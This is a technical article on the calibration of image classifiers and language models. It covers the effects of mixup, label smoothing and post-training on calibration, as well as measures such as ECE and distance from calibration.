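Mixup trains a network on blends of two randomly chosen training images. It averages their pixels, with weight λ on one image and 1 − λ on the other, and averages their labels with the same weights. A blend of 70% of a positive image and 30% of a negative one therefore has the label 0.7. A setting α controls how λ is drawn. With a small α, most blends are close to one of the originals, while with α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

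There is no simple formula for mixup's effect on ordinary images, because the network learns from blends and then has to classify unblended images. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, measured the effect with an 18-layer ResNet:

| Data set | No mixup | Moderate mixup (α = 0.4 or 0.5) | Strong mixup (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
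| CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% |

They attributed the high ECEs in the last column to underconfidence. The CIFAR-10 results support this. Overconfidence cannot contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was only 4%, so at least six of the ten percentage points of ECE must have come from underconfidence. Accuracy was 95.1% without mixup, 96.2% with moderate mixup and 96.0% with strong mixup, so a developer who tuned mixup for accuracy alone could easily end up with an underconfident model.

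Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained networks on blended images that kept the full label of the dominant image, to separate the effect of blending the images from that of blending the labels. Calibration no longer improved, so the blended labels must have been necessary for the improvement.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

Squared error and cross-entropy are both proper losses, so the true class probabilities minimize the expected value of each. Yet in 10 of the 11 comparisons by Mukhoti and colleagues, all but the binary sentiment task, networks trained with squared error had lower ECE before recalibration. After temperature scaling, networks trained with cross-entropy had lower ECE in 7 of the 11.

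A likely reason for the early advantage is the strength of the push that each loss gives to a logit. For a label y and an estimate p = σ(z), the derivatives with respect to z are

- cross-entropy: p − y
- squared error: 2(p − y) · p(1 − p)

The extra factor p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When the network already gives a positive case a probability of 0.99, the logit's gradient under squared error is about a fiftieth of its gradient under cross-entropy. Squared error therefore does less to enlarge the logits of cases the network has already fitted.

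The same factor weakens the correction of confident mistakes, which may explain why squared error sometimes reduced accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the error rate was 53.2% with squared error and 49.8% with cross-entropy. Squared error does not guarantee good calibration either. The binary sentiment network trained with it had a best temperature of 2.5, which means it was strongly overconfident.

### Whether these methods still help after recalibration

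In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, label smoothing, logit penalties and focal loss rarely kept their advantage over cross-entropy after temperature scaling. After histogram binning, cross-entropy had the lowest average ECE in all 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin.

Mukhoti and colleagues agree about label smoothing but found the opposite for focal loss. In all 11 of their comparisons, after temperature scaling, the network trained with label smoothing had a higher ECE than the one trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the network trained with focal loss had a lower ECE.

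Part of the disagreement may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method. They picked the exponent that gave the lowest ECE before recalibration, which favored strong settings that harmed the network in other ways. On a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, focal loss reduced accuracy from 73% to 59%. The conclusion that such training does not help after recalibration is therefore well supported for label smoothing but not for focal loss.

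Wang and colleagues attributed their result to a loss of information, which was visible in the logits. Networks trained with cross-entropy produced a wide range of logits, and examples learned early in training had different logits from those learned late. The other methods compressed the logits until the two groups overlapped.

Some of the miscalibration from label smoothing can still be corrected, though not by temperature scaling, because a single temperature can't fit its shape. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's ECE was 2.54% after temperature scaling but 0.94% after histogram binning, which can fit any shape.

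Müller and colleagues have more direct evidence that label smoothing discards information. Label smoothing raised their translation network's cross-entropy, whatever temperature they applied. They also trained small networks to imitate larger ones on handwritten digits. The larger network made fewer errors when trained on smoothed labels (0.59% instead of 0.67%), but the small network that imitated it made more (0.91% instead of 0.74%). Smoothing had removed details about how closely each image resembled the other classes.

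Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse of focal loss, which gives more weight to cases that the network classifies confidently. This usually increased overconfidence, as they expected. After temperature scaling, however, networks trained this way had a lower ECE than those trained with cross-entropy on both CIFAR data sets. So low ECE at the end of training is a poor predictor of how good the probabilities can be after correction.

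Research on training losses has continued, partly because recalibration needs extra labelled data. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an "unknown" class to the network's outputs. Their loss combines three elements:

- a focal weight, which emphasizes hard cases;
- a target that gradually blends the label with the network's own earlier predictions;
- a penalty that applies when a wrong class receives more probability than the unknown class.

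They report that their loss trains more stably and balances accuracy and calibration better than existing methods on four data sets. They also found that networks trained with existing methods could end up overconfident or underconfident, depending on the data set and architecture, and that changing the loss alone could make a network underconfident. In principle, their own loss could still do this. At one extreme setting, where the target stays equal to the label, the unknown class drops out of the formula and the loss becomes focal loss, whose optimum is underconfident in binary tasks.

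### What ConvNeXt's training recipe suggests

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports training it with label smoothing (s = 0.1) in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining, but not fine-tuning, also used mixup (α = 0.8) and CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another and mixes their labels accordingly.

The label-smoothing formula gives a rough estimate of the underconfidence to expect. With K classes, the optimum for each class is (1 − s)q + s/K. If a network would otherwise be calibrated, smoothing lowers its average confidence below its accuracy by

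s · (accuracy − 1/K)

For s = 0.1, 1,000 classes and an accuracy of 86.2%, the difference is 8.6 percentage points. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4%.

This close match is suggestive, but the link is inferred from a formula and a published recipe, and the 2025 study doesn't test it in a controlled experiment. Two other results show that the formula can be far off. For the smoothed network on Tiny-ImageNet, it predicts underconfidence of only 2.6 points, but the ECE was 15%. For the ConvNeXts that Pinto and colleagues tested, it predicts much higher ECEs than they measured, if those models followed the published recipe.

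Label smoothing is still a plausible cause, because Minderer and colleagues had already traced the underconfidence of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent to it. Pretraining data alone is a less likely explanation, because the ViT in the 2025 study also learned from the larger ImageNet and was not underconfident.

Large training sets could still strengthen the effect of smoothing. Wang and colleagues varied the CIFAR-10 training set from 3,000 to 40,000 images and found that larger sets needed less smoothing to reach their lowest ECE. With more data there was less overconfidence to offset, so a fixed setting such as s = 0.1 would be more likely to make the model underconfident. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same pretrained ConvNeXt with and without label smoothing, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each version.

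## Language models before and after post-training

Language models are mostly well calibrated after pretraining, but post-training often makes them overconfident. In pretraining, a neural network is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, usually by combining imitation of good responses with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network toward responses that earn a high score.

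### How a language model acts as a classifier

At each step, the network produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To use the model as a binary classifier, a researcher can write a prompt that contains a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probabilities of those two tokens. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. Then

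p = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

This is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so it is a class-probability estimate like the spam filter's. Multiple-choice questions work the same way, with the tokens A, B, C and D. Each option can also count as a separate binary case, with "this option is correct" as the positive class.

A researcher can instead ask the model how confident it is. This stated confidence is part of the generated text, so it can differ from the probability the model assigns to its answer. For example, a model could write "90%" even if it gave "True" a probability of only 0.6. A researcher can also sample many answers to the same question and measure how often the most common one appears.

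### Token and class probabilities, 2020 to 2023

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models with about 110 million parameters each. They fine-tuned the models on labelled examples, so the outputs were class probabilities rather than answers to a prompt. One binary task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They also tested the resulting classifiers on pairs of tweets.

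| Model | Pretrained | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | No | 85.85% | 3.37% | 9.79% |
| ESIM | No | 87.75% | 3.65% | 8.38% |
| BERT | Yes | 90.27% | 2.71% | 8.51% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 91.11% | 2.33% | 9.55% |

The pretrained models were more accurate and slightly better calibrated on the Quora pairs, but they were not clearly better calibrated on tweets. Temperatures of 1.34 and 1.39 reduced their ECE on the Quora pairs to below 1%, so they had been mildly overconfident.

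Label smoothing raised ECE on the Quora pairs to between 6% and 6.5%. Desai and Durrett changed the labels 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, which should make an otherwise calibrated binary classifier with 90% accuracy underconfident by about eight percentage points. The models' initial overconfidence would offset part of that, so the result fits the explanation for underconfidence in recent image models.

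By contrast, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities of three generative models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were not well calibrated on question answering. Scoring the text of an answer is difficult partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so neither number represents its probability for the answer itself.

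Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by listing lettered options in the prompt and reading only the probabilities of the letters. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tests, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

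Model size may have a different effect after fine-tuning. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions. This could be because a larger network can fit a limited set of labelled examples more closely.

Calibration also depended on the format of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. For a true/false test, they paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own sampled answers was harder for the model. Without examples in the prompt, its probability of "True" usually stayed near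 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved the calibration.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared one model before and after post-training on part of MMLU. In its plots, the ECE is 0.007 before and 0.074 after. The plots use the token probabilities of all four options, so 0.074 is worse than it looks. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is wrong with frequency e. On average, its probability for the chosen option is too high by e, and its probabilities for the other three are too low by e in total, so the average error over the four is e/2. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly. A model with that accuracy and complete confidence in every answer would have an ECE of only 0.068 on this measure.

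Even so, GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave answers an average probability of 0.96, they tended to be right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

### Why pretraining can calibrate and reinforcement learning need not

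Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, a proper loss, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts the true frequencies of the next token. Most of the training text is also new to the network when it is used, so the network can't lower its loss much by becoming more confident about examples it has memorized, as the ResNets of 2017 could.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, also point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue because the classification error is still falling.

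Reinforcement learning scores the responses a model produces, not the probabilities behind them. Take a true/false question for which "True" is correct with probability q, and suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "True" with probability p, its expected reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is one minus the expected absolute error. Absolute error is not a proper loss, so the reward is highest at p = 1 whenever q is above 0.5. A model that always gives the more probable answer gets the most reward, and its token probabilities no longer reflect any uncertainty.

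In practice, developers usually limit the change by subtracting a penalty, such as β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the base model's. If z is the base model's logit, the best new logit in this example is

z + (2q − 1)/β

With a calibrated base model and β = 0.5, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.98. Temperatures of about 1.9 and 1.7, respectively, would undo these changes, so a single temperature in between would nearly correct both.

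Real post-training is more complicated than this, but Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their models appeared very badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses based on people's preferences. A temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86, largely corrected the problem on three tests.

Human preferences can add a further bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites Leng and colleagues' finding that the models used to predict these preferences often favor confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

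### Which answers should be calibrated

A model calibrated on individual tokens might still be miscalibrated on the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues asked when ordinary pretraining should also produce calibration on meaning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, rather than using a single token's probability or the confidence the model states. The model is calibrated if this share matches how often the largest group is correct.

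Their argument extends to answer groups the earlier result that a classifier is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss. Suppose a model puts probability π on its most likely answer group and is right on a fraction a of such questions. Now multiply the probability of every response in that group by e^τ and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The expected cross-entropy changes by

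ln(1 − π + πe^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is π − a. If π equals a, no such change can lower the loss. If π = 0.7 and a = 0.6, setting τ to −0.44 lowers the loss by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence in general.

They then assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement. Because the model produces one token at a time, making "Paris" answers less likely overall requires changing the probabilities of its first words. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely each continuation is to end in a "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available throughout the response, the adjustment is easy in the sense that it needs only a small addition to the network.

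The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a difficult calculation that the model works through in writing, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet taken. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a loss that is not proper.

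More than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters mostly agreed with these predictions. The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions:

- Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated. Size made little difference, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.
- Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained only to imitate responses stayed fairly well calibrated. The version further trained with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, did not.
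- Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. Their most common answer was often right even when only a modest majority of the samples, or less, agreed on it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition more directly by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers without seeing its reasoning. The original models were better calibrated where the add-ons predicted better. This result supports the explanation, but the experiment covered only one model family on one set of school mathematics problems. The assumption that pretraining leaves no easy improvements has only partial theoretical support.

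The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there when the prompt listed the options, so a favorable format may sometimes compensate for the mismatch with the training text.

### Token probabilities in recent models

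Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. They tested the post-trained versions with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the assistant's. The ECEs below are computed from the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
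| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training raised average ECE from 6.2% to 19.3%, and the chat template raised it further to 22.0%. Most of the increase therefore came from the training, not the template. Accuracy rose in every model, so the increase does not reflect a loss of knowledge.

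The paper describes this ECE as an average over all four options, but the table probably shows the gap between confidence and accuracy for the chosen option only. With the chat template, the smaller Gemma was right 58% of the time. Even if it had been completely confident in every answer, its ECE over all options would be only 21%. Counting only the chosen option would give 42%, which is close to the published value. This Gemma was therefore probably almost completely confident whether it was right or wrong.

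Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found the same tendency in a wider set of models. After instruction tuning, most of these models put nearly all their probability on a single letter, though Mistral's did not.

The calibration of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their token probabilities on one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely kept the calibration of their base models or improved on it. Müller, Popovič and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, whereas that of the other two focused on one early. They suspect that differences in training are the cause but could not test this. The DeepSeek models in the study were smaller networks trained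 on R1's outputs. Such training normally uses cross-entropy, which may have helped preserve their calibration.

They also argue that recalibration cannot restore information once the probabilities have collapsed toward 0 and 1. That is true if the logits no longer distinguish strong answers from weak ones, but a histogram of probabilities cannot show whether they do. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look alike in a histogram, yet a temperature of 5 turns them into 0.80 and 0.91. Kadavath and colleagues' success with temperature scaling shows that the information can remain in the logits. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, without changing either model's parameters.

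Müller, Popovič and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was the only measure that was well calibrated in post-trained models, even after long reasoning. This appears to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. But one of the main summaries Müller and colleagues use is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which does not measure calibration. If accuracy were always half of confidence, the correlation would be perfect but the model would be badly overconfident. The two studies also used different questions and grouped the answers differently.

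### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is generally less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four MMLU options separately and asked whether it was correct. They recorded the token probability of "true" and, separately, the percentage the model wrote when asked for its confidence. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of the token probability was 10% before post-training and 29% with the chat template. The ECE of the written percentage was 39% and 61%, respectively. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that wrote a high number for almost anything would do very badly on this test.

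The result conflicts with earlier work by Tian and colleagues (2023), which the same paper cites. That work found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. The choice of models and the inclusion of wrong options may both contribute to the difference.

Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When the prompt presented an answer as the model's own, the probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average than when the same answer came from the user, and the written percentage was 18 points higher. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8 and 11 points. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, although it doesn't change the model.

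Müller, Popovič and colleagues found that language models reuse a few high percentages when they state their confidence. In instruction-tuned models, these percentages had no visible relation to accuracy. In gpt-oss, they matched accuracy somewhat better on difficult questions.

Recalibration can correct the average level of stated confidence if the method is flexible enough. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on rating the emotional intensity of texts. Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.668 to 0.035, but temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.372 because the model was usually wrong while stating high confidence, and temperature scaling cannot move a probability from above 0.5 to below it.

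### Training for calibration directly

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration if the score includes a proper loss. Suppose the model states a confidence c with its answer and receives y − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward is

q² − (c − q)²

The best stated confidence is c = q. The reward is then q², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. This reward applies to stated confidence and does not by itself calibrate the token probabilities.

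Other methods change the reward model or the fine-tuning stage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues for calibrated reward models, and Xiao and colleagues for fine-tuning that takes calibration into account. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1-mini to state target confidence values. Adding noise to the targets led the model to use a wider variety of values instead of mostly repeating a few.

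Kadavath and colleagues trained a separate binary output to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and trained the output on these labels with cross-entropy. Its probabilities were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the version trained only on trivia had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming tasks to the training data lowered the score to 0.108. The broader training also improved calibration on school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, but it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

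## How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The same predictions can count as well calibrated under one measure and badly calibrated under another. The main studies used different measures, numbers of bins and test set sizes, so part of their disagreement could come from measurement rather than from the networks.

### Confidence and class probabilities

Suppose a binary classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.8 in half its cases and 0.2 in the other half, while the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.3. Its confidence in the predicted class is always 0.8. It is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, so its accuracy is also 0.8 and its confidence ECE is zero. But its probability for the positive class is 0.10 too low in both groups, so its class-probability ECE is 0.10.

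A clinic that added up these probabilities would expect 50 positive cases in every 100 and find 60. Temperature scaling would not help, because the model's confidence already matches its accuracy.

With two classes, confidence ECE pools the outputs p and 1 − p. Pooling can cancel errors, as in the earlier spam example, but can't increase them, so the exact confidence ECE is never larger than the exact class-probability ECE.

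When there are more than two classes, a model's confidence doesn't show how it divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same confidence, but the second gives twice as much probability to the two most serious grades. They call a model strongly calibrated if its whole list of probabilities matches the observed frequencies. With two classes, this is the ordinary definition of calibration.

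Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, showed that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between correction methods. They corrected image classifiers with histogram binning, fitting either one correction for all classes or a separate one for each class. They then computed both the usual ECE and a version that measures the error within each class before averaging.

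| Data set | Measure | Uncorrected | One correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Usual ECE | 2.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-by-class ECE | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | Usual ECE | 6.7% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| ImageNet | Class-by-class ECE | 22.4% | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Each correction scores best on the measure that matches its design. On ImageNet, correcting each class separately made the usual ECE worse but gave the best class-by-class ECE. The class-by-class values are probably much too high, though, because the usual test set has only 50 images per class, which leaves very few in each bin.

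### Too few cases in a bin

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of positives in a bin of 100 cases with predictions close to 0.5 will rarely be exactly 0.5. Its standard deviation is 0.05, and its average distance from 0.5 is about 0.04. If every bin is like this one, the expected ECE is about 0.04 even though the true ECE is zero. Averaging over more bins doesn't reduce this bias, because ECE averages the absolute differences, which can't cancel out.

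For n cases with predictions near p, the average gap due to chance is about

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

With 400 cases near 0.5, this falls to 0.02. With 100 cases near 0.9, it is 0.024. Chance therefore inflates the ECE of a less accurate model more, since more of its confidences lie in the middle of the range. Minderer and colleagues give a more exact formula for the squared gap in a bin. If A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence, the expected inflation is

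(Var(A) + Var(C) − 2Cov(A, C)) / n

A more accurate model has a smaller Var(A), and its confidence tends to track its correctness more closely, which makes the last term larger. This is how changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and ECE among the BiT networks.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the inflation by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers to describe how often each confidence occurred and how accuracy varied with confidence. Because these curves determine the true calibration error, the researchers could simulate test sets of any size and compare the estimated error with the true error. They used the root-mean-square version of the error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

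Estimates of calibration error were inflated most for perfectly calibrated models. With 15 bins of equal width, the estimate could be two percentage points too high even with 5,000 cases. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates, because most confidences on CIFAR are close to 1, which leaves few cases in the lower equal-width bins.

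The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers. They identified the best method for three classifiers using the usual estimate and for seven using their own alternative. The alternative uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which observed accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The test suits the alternative, because the fitted curves that define the best method never fall either.

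A simpler remedy is to subtract the expected noise. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, studied a correction from meteorology that subtracts ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) from the squared gap in each bin, where ȳ is the observed share of positives and n is the number of cases in the bin. If 54 of 100 cases with a prediction of 0.50 turn out positive, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025, so the bin contributes −0.0009. Because contributions can be negative, chance errors in different bins can cancel. They proved that, with this correction, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to the number of bins.

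### Errors hidden inside a bin

Binning can also make the estimate too low. Nixon and colleagues describe a model that gives 450 positive cases a probability of 0.48 and 550 negative cases a probability of 0.42. The exact ECE is 0.465, because the share of positives is 1 among cases given 0.48 and 0 among cases given 0.42. With ten bins of equal width, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. Their average is 0.447 and the share of positives is 0.45, so the binned ECE is only 0.003. Ten bins with equal numbers of cases would give 0.42, because nine of them would contain only positive or only negative cases.

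Kumar and colleagues proved that binning never increases the exact calibration error, and that for any set of bins, some data give a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. In their construction, the true frequency jumps between 0 and 1 within each bin, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel.

They also looked for hidden error in a real network, an ImageNet classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling. Its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 images was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. The results for the ordinary ECE on CIFAR-10 were inconclusive. More bins also mean more sampling noise, so a rising estimate is convincing only after correcting for that noise.

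No finite sample can rule out hidden calibration error in a model with a continuous range of outputs without some assumption about how the frequency of the outcome varies with the prediction. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed fitting a smooth correction and then replacing the outputs in each bin with their average, which leaves only a limited number of probabilities to check. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 recalibration cases and 100 bins per class, this method had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

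If the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, and each of M bins holds the same number of cases, binning can understate the ECE by at most 1/M. That is one percentage point with 100 bins and 6.7 points with 15. Roelofs and colleagues argue that the first condition is reasonable for models trained with cross-entropy. The limit follows because, within a bin, the predictions differ from their mean by at most half the bin's width on average, and the true frequencies differ from theirs by at most half their range. The widths add up to at most 1 over all bins, as do the ranges, so the sum of the two halves averages at most 1/M per bin.

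Rankings can change even when the errors are small. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods for one CIFAR-10 network under 32 measures, which came from five two-way choices:

- equal-width or equal-count bins;
- the top probability or all of them;
- classes pooled or separate;
- very small probabilities included or excluded;
- absolute or squared gaps.

Six of the eight methods came first under at least one measure. Temperature scaling came first under four: the usual ECE and three similar measures. Changing only the bins of the usual ECE, from equal width to equal counts, moved temperature scaling from first place to fifth. The rankings are based on one network's predictions, and some of the differences between methods may be within sampling error.

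### Small changes with large effects

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's predictions can greatly change its exact ECE. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a model gives every positive case a probability of 0.51 and every negative case 0.49. Its exact ECE is 0.49. Moving each prediction by 0.01, to 0.50, would reduce the ECE to zero. The model would then count as perfectly calibrated, although the change is too small to matter for most purposes.

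*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a measure that avoids this jump. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = min E|f(X) − g(X)|, over all calibrated classifiers g

This distance is never larger than the exact ECE. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof for forecasts made one after another, and the same argument works for a fixed classifier. Replacing every prediction p with its observed frequency c(p) produces a calibrated classifier, and the average size of that change is the ECE. Another calibrated classifier may be closer, as is the one that always predicts 0.50 in this example.

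Finding the distance directly would mean searching over all calibrated classifiers. The smooth calibration error is easier to compute:

smCE(f) = max E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))], over weight functions w

The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and w(p) and w(p′) may differ by no more than |p − p′|. Without the second condition, weights of +1 wherever the prediction is too low and −1 wherever it is too high would maximize the error, and the result would be the exact ECE. In the example, the weight would have to jump from −1 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51. The condition allows a difference of only 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is ½ · 0.49 · 0.02, or about 0.005.

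The table compares this model with the one described by Nixon and colleagues.

| Measure | Predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 | Predictions of 0.48 and 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.49 | 0.465 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0.465 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.01 | at most 0.03 |

With ten bins, the first model's two predictions fall in different bins while the second model's fall in the same bin, and with 15 bins the reverse is true. The values in the last two rows don't depend on binning.

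*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* calls a measure consistent if the distance from calibration bounds it above and below, so that one is small only when the other is. The smooth calibration error is consistent, but the ECE and its usual binned estimates are not. The paper also describes ways to fix binning, such as adding the average bin width to the binned ECE. The sum can't be smaller than the distance, because moving each prediction to the mean of its bin changes it by less than the bin's width, and then moving it to the bin's observed frequency, which makes the predictions calibrated, changes it by the gap that the binned ECE averages.

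The smooth calibration error also only approximates the distance. Researchers who evaluate a classifier usually have only its predictions and the labels, while the distance can also depend on the inputs. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) therefore considers the smallest and largest distances compatible with the predictions and labels. The smooth calibration error is within a constant factor of the smallest, and the largest is at most four times the square root of the smallest. If the smallest distance is 0.01, this guarantees only that the largest is at most 0.4. The paper shows that no measure based only on predictions and labels can approximate the distance better than the smooth calibration error does.

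These measures apply to class probabilities. The calibration of confidence can also jump when a prediction crosses 0.5, because the predicted class changes. The model with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 classifies every case correctly with a confidence of 0.51, so it is underconfident by 0.49 even under a smooth measure.

### Acting on the predictions

A small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose 80 of 100 emails are spam, and a filter gives each spam email a probability of 0.79 of being spam and each legitimate one 0.81. Predicting 0.80 for every email would be calibrated, and each of the filter's predictions is within 0.01 of that, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01. As before, keeping a spam email does one unit of harm and deleting a legitimate one does four, so a user who trusts the filter deletes every email with a probability above 0.8. This deletes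 the 20 legitimate emails and keeps all the spam, which does 160 units of harm. Deleting every email, or none, would do 80.

The exact ECE of this filter is 0.33, which is a better warning. With these harms, trusting a model's probability p instead of the true frequency c(p) adds at most five times the ECE in harm per email, on average. It adds harm only when p and c(p) lie on opposite sides of 0.8. The extra harm is then 5 · |c(p) − 0.8|, which can't exceed 5 · |c(p) − p|. For this filter, the limit is 1.65 units per email and the actual extra harm is 1.60.

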